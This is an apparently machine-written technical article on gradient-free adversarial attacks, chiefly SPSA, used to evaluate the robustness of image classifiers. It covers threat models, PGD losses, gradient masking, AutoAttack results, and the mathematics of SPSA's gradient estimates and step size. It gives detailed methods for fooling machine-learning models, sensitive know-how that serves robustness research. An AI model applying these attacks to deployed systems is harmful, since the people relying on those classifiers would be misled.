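# Gradient-free attacks such as SPSA in adversarial robustness evaluation

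## Why measured robustness depends on the attack

A gradient-free attack searches for small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, using only the classifier's outputs. Researchers measuring the robustness of image classifiers run such attacks alongside projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack, which follows the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixel values. A common choice is SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates this gradient by changing all pixels at once in random directions and comparing losses. SPSA needs far more computation than PGD and finds fewer adversarial images on many models. Evaluators still run it because PGD can fail on a classifier that has many adversarial images, and that classifier then gets the same score as a robust one.

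### Adversarial images and the threat model

An adversarial image is an ordinary image plus a perturbation that is too small to change the right answer but makes the classifier give a wrong one. An evaluator must decide in advance what counts as small and what the attacker knows. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

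The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For images, the attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed. Under the common ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change all the pixel values at once, but none by more than ε. Each image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each number up or down by as much as 8 levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted this budget for its public leaderboard of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Papers also write this budget as ε = 8 (on the 0–255 scale) or, rounded, as 0.031 (on the 0–1 scale).

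Real attackers need not stay within an ℓ∞ budget. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the budget as a well-defined minimum, because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has less access, and how much less varies. The attacker may see the probability of every class or only the predicted label, may have a limited number of queries (forward passes of the model on one image), and may or may not have the training data.

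### PGD and its two losses

PGD starts at a random point inside the allowed region around the image $x$ and then repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed region. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each value to its allowed range. A value that began at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108, so if a step takes it to 110, the projection clips it to 108.

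Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main argument for trusting this procedure. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, which would make PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, and their experiments used only ordinary and adversarially trained networks (those trained on images that an attack produces), so it gives no reason to trust PGD on a model whose gradients are misleading.

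The choice of $L$ matters more than it might seem. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability $p_y$ that the model gives to the correct class. In terms of the logits $z_k$, the raw class scores that the model turns into probabilities, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

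If the model is extremely confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to zero. In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not affect PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the correct logit leads each of nine others by 20, and the term that pushes the correct logit down disappears. At a lead of about 100, the remaining terms also round to zero, and PGD stays where it started.

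The margin loss avoids the probabilities altogether:

$$M(x, y) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and it is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the image. Cross-entropy has no fixed threshold that separates correct predictions from wrong ones. A model that gives the correct class 20% and each of the nine others about 9% classifies the image correctly with a cross-entropy of 1.61, while a model that gives the correct class 45% and another class 55% misclassifies it with a cross-entropy of only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy can therefore raise the loss without getting closer to an error. The logit margin goes back to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), where it appears in targeted form as one of seven candidate objectives.

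The attacker has to push the margin down, so the plus sign in the PGD update becomes a minus. (The paper that introduced SPSA as a test of defences prints a plus beside a margin loss that it minimises, and anyone who copies the formula literally will get an attack that makes the classifier more confident.)

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

RobustBench defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Checking every perturbation is infeasible. If pixel values are whole numbers and each can change by up to 8 levels, a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3,072 permitted versions. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

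Evaluators instead report the share of images still classified correctly after a particular attack. One forward pass can confirm an adversarial image once it is found, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. The reported share is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, which are sometimes close to the upper bounds. For one handwritten-digit classifier by Zhang and colleagues, a certificate guarantees 93.32% accuracy, and the best attacks of 2020 left 93.96%. The gap is usually larger, because certificates often greatly understate the robustness of models that weren't trained for certification.

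The bound can be very loose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested dozens of published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of three gradient-based attacks and the gradient-free Square Attack. Two of the gradient-based attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a margin loss rescaled so that multiplying all logits by a constant does not change it. The table gives their results for the adversarially trained network of Mądry et al. and for three defences published in 2019 and 2020 by Atzmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al. The budget is 8/255 or 0.031, and all figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly.

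| Defence | No attack | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, rescaled margin | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

Each row of the table shows the same classifier under different attacks. On the adversarially trained network, the two gradient attacks agree to within half a point and the gradient-free attack is weaker, as one would hope. The model of Pang and colleagues appears almost fully robust under the cross-entropy attack but has no robustness at all. For the model of Atzmon and colleagues, Croce and Hein found that the scale of the logits made almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient zero. Dividing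 the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, made PGD much more effective. On the model of Xiao and colleagues, different attacks succeed on different images, so measured robustness is lower with all the attacks combined than with any single one. This is why AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its attacks breaks it.

AutoAttack figures are upper bounds too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at 8/255, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a best of 75.28%. The best model uses a method, described in *MeanSparse* (2024), that sparsifies a trained network's internal features. *MeanSparse* also includes an attack designed against the method, which lowered a smaller network's accuracy further than 50-step PGD did. The method still helped, as the lowest accuracies were 53.56% and 55.26% at two settings, compared with 51.56%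 without it.

### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this gap a name and a definition. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for a loss on its output $m_\theta$, and $N_\epsilon(x)$ for the set of permitted versions of the image $x$. The adversarial risk is the average worst-case loss:

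$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

An actual attack $f$ returns one permitted image $f(\theta, x, y)$, which may or may not be the worst. The loss that an evaluation reports is therefore a surrogate:

$$\hat{L}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta, x, y)), y)\big]$$

The model's obscurity to the attack is $L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, obscurity equals measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy.

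True robust accuracy is normally unknown, so obscurity is too, but a second attack that leaves lower accuracy gives a lower bound on it. The model of Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy and 40.22% under AutoAttack, so its obscurity to the cross-entropy attack is at least 39.45 percentage points. The bound is exact in rare cases such as the model of Pang and colleagues, where an attack reduced accuracy to zero, the lowest possible value. That model's obscurity is 89.48 points to the cross-entropy attack and 35.82 points to Square Attack.

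A model is obscure only relative to a particular attack, which makes obscurity easier to reason about than robustness. It is very hard to judge from a new defence's design whether it has any adversarial images. Uesato and colleagues propose asking whether a given attack would find such images if they existed, which can often be answered by looking at the defence's components.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

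For PGD, the most important source of obscurity is gradient masking, where adversarial images exist but the model's gradients fail to lead the attack to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that results from a defence's design, and distinguished three forms of it.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. JPEG compression of the input, for instance, rounds numbers, so an infinitesimal change to a pixel usually changes nothing downstream.
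- Stochastic gradients depend on random draws at test time. If a defence resizes and pads each image at random, PGD computes a gradient for one draw and the classifier then uses another.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. PixelDefend, a defence of this period, runs an optimisation loop that makes the image more probable under a generative model before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks away on its path back through the loop.

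The team examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. By repairing the gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. RobustBench later excluded models with zero gradients, a random forward pass or an internal optimisation loop, which closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients. Its scores therefore come from models on which gradient attacks have a reasonable chance of working, and evaluators of the excluded kinds of model have no comparable standard.

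Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports it in classifiers of ballot images that had no defence designed to cause it. The trained networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and floating-point limits turned the gradients to zero. This made robustness look falsely high until the researchers changed the loss. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes another case among defences that compress an image to remove the perturbation. Only one of these defences withstood 400 steps of PGD even at a large budget. When the researchers replaced its gradient with random noise, the attack did about as well as before, which showed that the gradient was no more useful to PGD than noise.

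### Ignoring gradients with the whole model in hand

A white-box attacker can compute gradients and also has everything a gradient-free attack needs, so an ideal white-box attack would never do worse than a gradient-free one. Athalye and colleagues therefore list better results from a gradient-free attack as one sign that a defence is masking its gradients. Carlini and colleagues call testing for masking the most important reason to run gradient-free attacks, and advise comparing the attacks on each image as well as on average.

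The test works because the two searches use different information. A gradient describes how the loss responds to infinitesimal changes in the current image, while a gradient-free attack compares losses at points a finite distance apart. If a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 4, for example, the derivative of the rounded value is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns zeros and PGD never moves from its starting point. But raising a pixel by 4 generally gives a different loss from lowering it by 4, and a gradient-free attack can use that difference to choose a direction.

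SPSA is only partly independent of PGD as a check. Both attacks often minimise the same loss, and some defences defeat both. According to Carlini and colleagues, the models on which gradient-free attacks fail are most commonly randomised ones. Thresholded outputs can also make these attacks fail. Researchers still use the check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on a range of classifiers and reports that SPSA was the weaker attack on every type except a classifier with a Laplace kernel, in which it diagnoses gradient masking.

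Mądry and colleagues introduced "zero order" attacks as those of an adversary who can evaluate the classifier on chosen examples but gets no gradients. Much of the later work on gradient-free attacks assumes the same adversary, an outsider who sends images to a deployed system and reads the outputs. In a test of such a system, a cap of 1,000 queries or an interface that returns only labels is part of the threat model, and withstanding 1,000 queries is evidence of robustness to outsiders with that limit. A white-box evaluation that uses a gradient-free attack does not simulate an outsider, so the same limits have no justification there. The evaluator can read the logits at full precision and run as many queries as the hardware allows, and a high score after 1,000 queries may mean only that the search stopped too early. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to the outsider under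 the same budget, but a system that resists the outsider may still be vulnerable to anyone who obtains the weights.

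## How SPSA attacks a classifier without gradients

SPSA predates research on adversarial images. *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (Spall, 1992) introduced it for minimising functions that one can measure, possibly with noise, but not differentiate. The classical method changes one variable at a time and compares the function's values on either side. Estimating one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image this way takes 6,144 loss evaluations, two for each of its 3,072 pixel values. SPSA changes every variable at once in a random direction and needs two evaluations per gradient estimate, however many variables there are. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) compared the two methods on a neural network with 412 weights that controlled a simulated wastewater plant. After the same number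 of steps they were about equally accurate, but SPSA used 2 evaluations per step and the classical method used 824.

Uesato and colleagues adapted SPSA to attack image classifiers in 2018 and released their code through CleverHans, a library of attacks. The library's manual, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), wrongly credits Uesato and colleagues with introducing SPSA itself.

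### One step of the attack

Let $f$ be the loss the attacker wants to minimise, usually the margin loss, and let $x_0$ be the original image, with $D$ pixel values. The attack starts at a random point in the allowed region and repeats five operations.

1. Draw $n$ random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Each has $D$ entries, and each entry is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
2. Evaluate the loss at $x_t + \delta v_i$ and at $x_t - \delta v_i$ for every $i$, where $\delta$ is a small fixed number. This takes $2n$ queries.
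3. Turn each pair of losses into a gradient estimate, and average the $n$ estimates:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x_t + \delta v_i) - f(x_t - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat g_i$$

4. Step against $\bar g$, to get $x'_t$.
5. Clip every pixel value of $x'_t$ to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the valid pixel range. The result is $x_{t+1}$.

Suppose that $\delta$ is 0.01 and that the margin is 3.02 at $x_t + \delta v$ and 2.98 at $x_t - \delta v$. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by $2\delta = 0.02$ gives 2, so the estimate is $+2$ for every pixel value that $v$ raised and $-2$ for every one that it lowered. The magnitude is the same for all of them because a single direction can't show which pixels caused the change. Separating the pixels that matter from the rest requires averaging the estimates over many directions.

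Anyone who implements the attack from the 2018 paper has to correct two lines of its Algorithm 1. The second loss evaluation appears as $f(x - \delta v_i)$, without the subscript $t$ on $x$. Both evaluations must be centred on the current image $x_t$, or the difference will mix the effect of $v_i$ with the distance the attack has already travelled. The projection appears as

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_{x \in N_\epsilon(x_0)} \lVert x'_t - x_0 \rVert$$

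The quantity to minimise doesn't contain $x$, so every permitted image is a solution. It should be $\lVert x'_t - x \rVert$, which picks the permitted image closest to $x'_t$, as the clipping in step 5 does. The paper's PGD formula, equation 7, has a misprinted plus sign where Algorithm 1 correctly has a minus.

Algorithm 1 also multiplies by $v_i^{-1}$, the vector of reciprocals, where the formula above has $v_i$. The two are equal when the entries are $\pm 1$, but they can differ in Spall's general form, where dividing by a random number close to zero produces very large estimates. His convergence conditions require the reciprocals to have finite moments, which rules out normal and uniform distributions but allows $\pm 1$. Spall reports that $\pm 1$ entries are optimal in the long run, though other choices can do better over a small number of steps.

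Uesato and colleagues took each step with Adam, an optimiser common in neural-network training. Adam keeps a running average of past estimates and divides it by their typical size, so each pixel value moves by at most about the learning rate in one step. Neither Adam nor the alternative, a sign step as in PGD, depends on the overall scale of the estimate. This made a bug in the CleverHans code nearly harmless. A user found that the code multiplied the estimate by an extra factor of $\delta$, which made it 100 times too small at the default setting. The same bug would have almost stopped an attack that used plain gradient steps.

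The 2018 experiments used $\delta = 0.01$, a learning rate of 0.01, $n = 8{,}192$ and at most 100 steps. They stopped early once the margin fell below $-5$, which is well past misclassification, and many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. The paper gives budgets on the 0–255 scale but doesn't state the units of $\delta$ or the learning rate. These can't be on the 0–255 scale, because 100 steps of 0.01 would move a pixel value by only about one level out of a budget of 8. Torchattacks, another attack library, uses a default $\delta$ of 0.01 with a budget of 8/255, which implies a 0–1 scale, where 0.01 is about 2.5 levels.

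### How accurate the estimated direction is

A linear loss, $f(x) = g \cdot x + b$, shows where the estimate's errors come from. Its gradient is $g$ everywhere, and the difference between the two evaluations is exactly $2\delta\,(g \cdot v)$. The estimate is therefore $(g \cdot v)\,v$, and its entry for pixel value $j$ is

$$\hat g_j = g_j + \sum_{k \neq j} g_k v_k v_j$$

Each product $v_k v_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the sum averages to zero and the estimate is unbiased for any $\delta$. But for any single direction the sum is large, because the effects of the other 3,071 pixel values add noise to the estimate for this one.

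The length of the estimate gives the amount of noise. A vector of $\pm 1$ entries has squared length $D$, and $(g \cdot v)^2$ averages to $\lVert g \rVert^2$, so the squared length of one estimate averages $D \lVert g \rVert^2$. Averaging $n$ independent estimates leaves the true part alone and divides the variance by $n$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 = \lVert g \rVert^2 \left(1 + \frac{D-1}{n}\right)$$

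The component of $\bar g$ along the true gradient still averages $\lVert g \rVert$. Dividing it by the typical length of $\bar g$ gives the expected cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\cos(\bar g, g)] \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n + D - 1}}$$

A cosine of 1 means a perfect direction and 0 means a direction at right angles to the gradient. (The formula replaces the average of a ratio by a ratio of averages. For a gradient spread over many pixels, this makes it about 25% too high at $n = 1$ and less than 2% too high from $n = 16$.)

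The table applies the formula to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet images at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). It also gives the share of pixel values for which $\bar g$ has the right sign, assuming all entries of the true gradient are equally large. A sign step depends entirely on this share, which would be 50% with random guessing.

| Directions per step | CIFAR-10: cosine | CIFAR-10: correct signs | ImageNet: cosine | ImageNet: correct signs |
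|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.07 | 53% | 0.01 | 50% |
| 128 | 0.20 | 58% | 0.03 | 51% |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 72% | 0.08 | 53% |
| 8,192 | 0.85 | 95% | 0.23 | 59% |

With the published 8,192 directions, SPSA almost reproduces the gradient on CIFAR-10, with an expected cosine of 0.85. On ImageNet, the same setting gives an estimate about as good as 170 directions give on CIFAR-10, and reaching 0.85 would take about 400,000 directions per step. Library defaults are far lower. ARES, a library for robustness testing, uses 10 samples, which gives an expected cosine of 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.01 on ImageNet. Torchattacks uses 128 samples and by default takes a single step, which moves a pixel value about 2.5 levels when the budget allows 8. A failed attack at either default is therefore hardly any evidence that a classifier is robust.

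A low cosine between the estimated and true gradients slows the attack but doesn't necessarily stop it. On a linear loss, a step with cosine 0.20 still reduces the loss at a fifth of the best possible rate, and the errors of different steps partly cancel because they are independent. At its usual setting, Adam's running average also removes as much noise as a plain average of 19 estimates would. If the gradient barely changes over those steps, 128 directions per step act like about 2,400, and the cosine of the running average rises from 0.20 to about 0.66. The gain is smaller when the gradient changes quickly, because the older estimates are out of date.

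Spall makes a much stronger claim for SPSA, that one random change in all variables is as informative for optimisation as a full set of one-at-a-time changes. This result applies in the long run, near a minimum, with noisy measurements. If it held for attacks, SPSA would need 3,072 times fewer loss evaluations than coordinate-wise differences on CIFAR-10. It doesn't hold for a linear loss without noise, where, as calculated above, 3,072 coordinate-wise differences give the exact gradient and 3,072 random directions give a cosine of 0.71. Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks to zero and the interference between variables shrinks with it. An attack usually pushes the image to the edge of the allowed region, where both are still large.

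Random directions give a stronger signal, however. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image typically changes the loss about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as much as changing one value by the same amount, so rounding errors and random defences disturb the measurement less.

On an ordinary differentiable network, one backward pass gives the exact gradient, so using SPSA would not be justified. Spall advises using gradients whenever they are "conveniently and reliably available", but when a model masks its gradients, they are unreliable even though they are still convenient to compute.

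### What a finite step averages away

On a curved loss the estimate is no longer unbiased. Expanding the loss around $x$ gives an average error, for pixel value $j$, of

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_j] - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \approx \delta^2 \left( \frac{1}{6}\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_j^3} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \neq j} \frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_j\, \partial x_k^2} \right)$$

The second-derivative terms cancel because the attack measures the loss on both sides of $x$. Optimisation theorists treat the remaining bias as a defect and shrink $\delta$ towards zero over the run to remove it. Against a masked model, this bias is the reason to use SPSA, because an unbiased estimate of a misleading gradient would be just as misleading.

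Take a loss with a single pixel value $x$:

$$L(x) = x + 0.02 \sin(200x)$$

The overall slope is 1, so an attacker who wants to reduce $L$ should lower $x$. The ripple changes $L$ by at most 0.02 either way, but it is so rapid that it dominates the derivative, $1 + 4\cos(200x)$, which swings between $-3$ and $5$. The derivative is negative at 42% of positions, and there gradient descent moves the wrong way. With small steps, gradient descent gets stuck in the nearest dip of the ripple, less than 0.032 away.

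With one variable, the SPSA estimate is the same for $v = 1$ and $v = -1$, and it equals the central difference:

$$\frac{L(x+\delta) - L(x-\delta)}{2\delta} = 1 + \frac{0.02\,\sin(200\delta)}{\delta}\cos(200x)$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the factor in front of the cosine is $-0.22$. The estimate stays between 0.78 and 1.22, so it has the right sign everywhere. The ripple changes the loss by at most 0.04 between any two points, while the overall slope changes it by 0.1 between probes 0.1 apart.

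The same calculation works for any number of pixels. Take a wave $\cos(w \cdot x)$, where the vector $w$ gives its frequency in each pixel value. The two evaluations differ by

$$\cos(w \cdot (x + \delta v)) - \cos(w \cdot (x - \delta v)) = -2 \sin(w \cdot x)\,\sin(\delta\, w \cdot v)$$

To get the expected estimate for pixel value $j$, multiply by $v_j / 2\delta$ and average over the random signs. They are independent, so the average splits into one factor per pixel value:

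$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_j] = -\sin(w \cdot x)\; \frac{\sin(\delta w_j)}{\delta} \prod_{k \neq j} \cos(\delta w_k)$$

The true derivative is $-\sin(w \cdot x)\, w_j$, so SPSA replaces $w_j$ by $\sin(\delta w_j)/\delta$ times the product of cosines. If every $\delta w_k$ is close to zero, the sine term is almost $w_j$, the product is almost 1, and the estimate nearly matches the gradient. For high frequencies, each factor in the product is below 1 in absolute value and the sine term can't exceed $1/\delta$, so the wave contributes much less to the estimate than to the gradient. A well-behaved loss is a sum of such waves with different frequencies and phases. The estimate is linear in the loss, so it damps each wave separately and damps high-frequency waves the most.

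The damping occurs because SPSA estimates the slope of a blurred version of the loss, whereas backpropagation computes the slope of the loss itself. A central difference in one variable is the derivative of the loss averaged over the interval between the two probes. SPSA also averages over the other pixels by moving them up or down by $\delta$ at random. This averaging also works against a defence that rounds pixel values to multiples of 4. With $\delta = 0.01$ the two probes are 5.1 levels apart, so each pixel value crosses at least one rounding boundary between them, and the estimate roughly recovers the slope the loss would have without rounding.

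How much SPSA smooths a ripple depends on how the ripple is distributed over the pixels, and the example with one variable often overstates the smoothing. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a ripple in a single pixel value that completes a cycle every 8 levels, the estimate retains only 45% of the ripple's slope. Suppose the ripple is instead spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, so that it completes a cycle when every value moves 8 levels in the matching direction, as in a sign step. The estimate then retains 99.9% of the slope, and SPSA follows the ripple as closely as PGD does. This is because a random vector matches that direction on only about half the pixel values, so the contributions nearly cancel and the two probes fall at almost the same point of the wave. Reducing the estimated slope even to 61% of its true value would take a $\delta$ of about 0.28, more than a quarter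 of the full pixel range.

SPSA smooths an evenly distributed ripple if the ripple's cycle is short enough. With a cycle of 0.14 levels, $\delta = 0.01$ leaves 12% of the ripple's slope. One-at-a-time differences with the same $\delta$ would leave more than 99.9%, because changing a single pixel barely moves the image along the wave. Changing all the pixels together therefore increases the smoothing as well as reducing the number of evaluations.

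The formula gives the expected estimate, but each individual estimate also includes error from the ripple at its two probes. For a ripple of amplitude $A$, this error can be as large as $A/\delta$ in every entry. Only averaging over more directions removes it, which takes more queries. An attack that uses few directions can therefore fail on a masked model even though its expected direction is right.

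### The choice of δ

If $\delta$ is too small, SPSA reproduces the misleading gradient that PGD follows. In the one-variable example, $\delta = 0.001$ gives estimates between $-2.97$ and $4.97$, barely different from the derivative. The usual $\delta = 0.01$ still gives estimates between $-0.82$ and $2.82$, with the wrong sign at 31% of positions. Any $\delta$ above 0.02 gives the right sign at every position. On the model that rounds to multiples of 4, $\delta = 0.001$ puts the probes about half a level apart, so after a random start only about one pixel value in eight crosses a boundary and the others contribute nothing.

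Rounding error sets another lower limit on $\delta$. The two losses typically differ by about $2\delta \lVert g \rVert$. Suppose the gradient of the margin has length 1 on the 0–1 scale and the logits are around 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers of that size are about 0.000001 apart. At $\delta = 0.01$ the difference is 0.02, which is easily resolved, but at $\delta = 0.000001$ it is only two units in the last place. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use to speed up forward passes, the spacing is about 0.008 in one common format and 0.06 in another, bfloat16. Rounding in bfloat16 would erase most of the differences even at $\delta = 0.01$. Running the model at reduced precision can therefore create a new form of masking that affects the gradient-free attack.

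Randomness in the model acts in the same way. If the classifier resizes or pads the image at random, the two evaluations differ even when $\delta$ is zero, and dividing by $2\delta$ magnifies the discrepancy. Let $r$ be the variance of this noise in the loss difference, divided by the variance of the part that the perturbation causes. For a linear loss, the expected cosine becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\cos(\bar g, g)] \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n + D - 1 + rD}}$$

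If the noise is as large as the signal, $r$ is 1 and the attack needs about twice as many directions for the same accuracy. Halving $\delta$ multiplies $r$ by four. This is one reason SPSA with standard settings can fail on the randomised models that Carlini and colleagues warn about. A larger $\delta$ or more directions may be enough to fix the attack.

Cross-entropy can be completely flat at the probes when the model is very confident, and then no choice of $\delta$ helps. An SPSA attack should therefore use the margin loss.

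A $\delta$ that is too large blurs the structure that the attacker needs. Averaging over a much wider neighbourhood can hide a narrow pocket of adversarial images. The smoothing factors also change sign, so a large $\delta$ can reverse a wave as well as weaken it. At $\delta = 0.05$, the ripple in the one-variable example contributes to the estimate with the opposite sign, but the contribution is too small to do harm. If the wave were the real structure of the loss, the attack would climb it instead of descending. This $\delta$ also exceeds a budget of 8/255 (0.031). The attacker may evaluate the model outside the allowed region, since only the final image has to satisfy the budget, but the estimate then depends on parts of the loss that the attack can never reach.

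The best value depends on the width of the features that make the gradient misleading, which the evaluator seldom knows in advance. The three libraries all use 0.01, so agreement between their results is little help in judging whether another value would have worked better.

### The claim that SPSA finds global optima

Uesato and colleagues further support SPSA by citing a 2001 conference paper by John Maryak and Daniel Chin as showing that SPSA's random perturbations let it converge to the global minimum under appropriate conditions. If this held for attacks, a failed SPSA attack would be strong evidence of robustness. Uesato and colleagues concede that the assumptions "do not hold exactly" in their setting, and they use the result only to illustrate how finite perturbations differ from infinitesimal ones.

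Many global optimisation methods add random noise to each step so that the search can escape from local minima, and reduce the noise over time. Maryak and Chin (2008), in *Global Random Optimization by Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*, prove that the error in the SPSA estimate can have the same effect without added noise. Their proof requires a loss with three continuous derivatives, and a step size and $\delta$ that both shrink towards zero at suitable rates. Further conditions restrict how the noise behaves and how the search can move between minima. The result applies in the limit of infinitely many steps.

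An attack violates most of these conditions by a wide margin. It keeps $\delta$ and the learning rate fixed and stops after about 100 steps. Networks with the common ReLU activation aren't differentiable everywhere, and a defence that rounds its input is discontinuous. Johns Hopkins APL, Spall's laboratory, lists a 2007 modification of SPSA that converges on non-differentiable functions, but the attack uses the standard algorithm. Averaging thousands of directions also removes most of the noise that is supposed to help the search escape local minima.

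The experiments behind the claim are impressive at first sight. Maryak and Chin, in *Global Optimization via SPSA*, a workshop paper from 2002, minimised a function of ten variables that has a large number of local minima:

$$L(t) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{10} t_i^2 - 40 \prod_{i=1}^{10} \cos(t_i)$$

SPSA reached the global minimum of $-40$ in all ten runs with 2,500 evaluations each. A genetic algorithm with 50,000 evaluations reached it once, and a fast form of simulated annealing, also with 50,000 evaluations, never reached it.

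Smoothing explains this success at least as well as noise does. Maryak and Chin started with $\delta = 2$, which is very large for waves that repeat every 6.3 units. The product of cosines is an average of waves whose frequencies are all $\pm 1$, so the damping formula multiplies its slope by $\frac{\sin 2}{2}\cos^9 2$, or about $-0.0002$. What remains in the expected estimate is the slope of the first term, a smooth bowl whose lowest point is also the global minimum. $\delta$ shrank so slowly that after 1,250 steps it was still about 1, where the factor is about 0.005. On average, the search hardly felt the local minima at all. (The decay exponent for $\delta$ was 0.101, outside the range from 1/6 to 1/2 that the 2002 theorem requires. The 2008 version widens the range to include it.)

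The blurred version of a classifier's loss is not guaranteed to have its lowest point at an adversarial image. Results from Uesato and colleagues are also evidence against the claim that SPSA searches globally in practice. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 51% under SPSA with 8,192 directions per step and 47% under PGD, so SPSA missed adversarial images that PGD found for at least 4% of the test images.

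## Other gradient-free attacks and how to choose

ZOO, NES and the bandit attacks estimate a gradient and follow it, as SPSA does. Square Attack and SimBA instead try a change to the image and keep it if the loss improves. All of these attacks are score-based, meaning they need the model's class scores. Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and RayS are decision-based and need only the predicted label.

### Gradient estimators: ZOO, NES and bandits

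*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates slopes with the classical method of changing one pixel value at a time. A full gradient for the paper's largest images, 299 by 299 pixels, would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO updates only 128 randomly chosen pixel values at each step, using Adam and two queries per value to estimate the slope. On large images, it first searches for a 32 by 32 perturbation that it enlarges to full size, then switches to a finer grid when progress stalls. Starting with a coarse grid saves queries, but an adversarial perturbation that coarse may not exist.

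Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who receives probabilities and not logits, and they took logarithms. The normalising term of the probabilities cancels in the difference:

$$\log p_y - \log p_j = z_y - z_j$$

An evaluator who has only probabilities can still compute the margin loss if the probabilities are precise enough. If the system rounds the top probability to 1 and the others to 0, the evaluator can't recover the margin.

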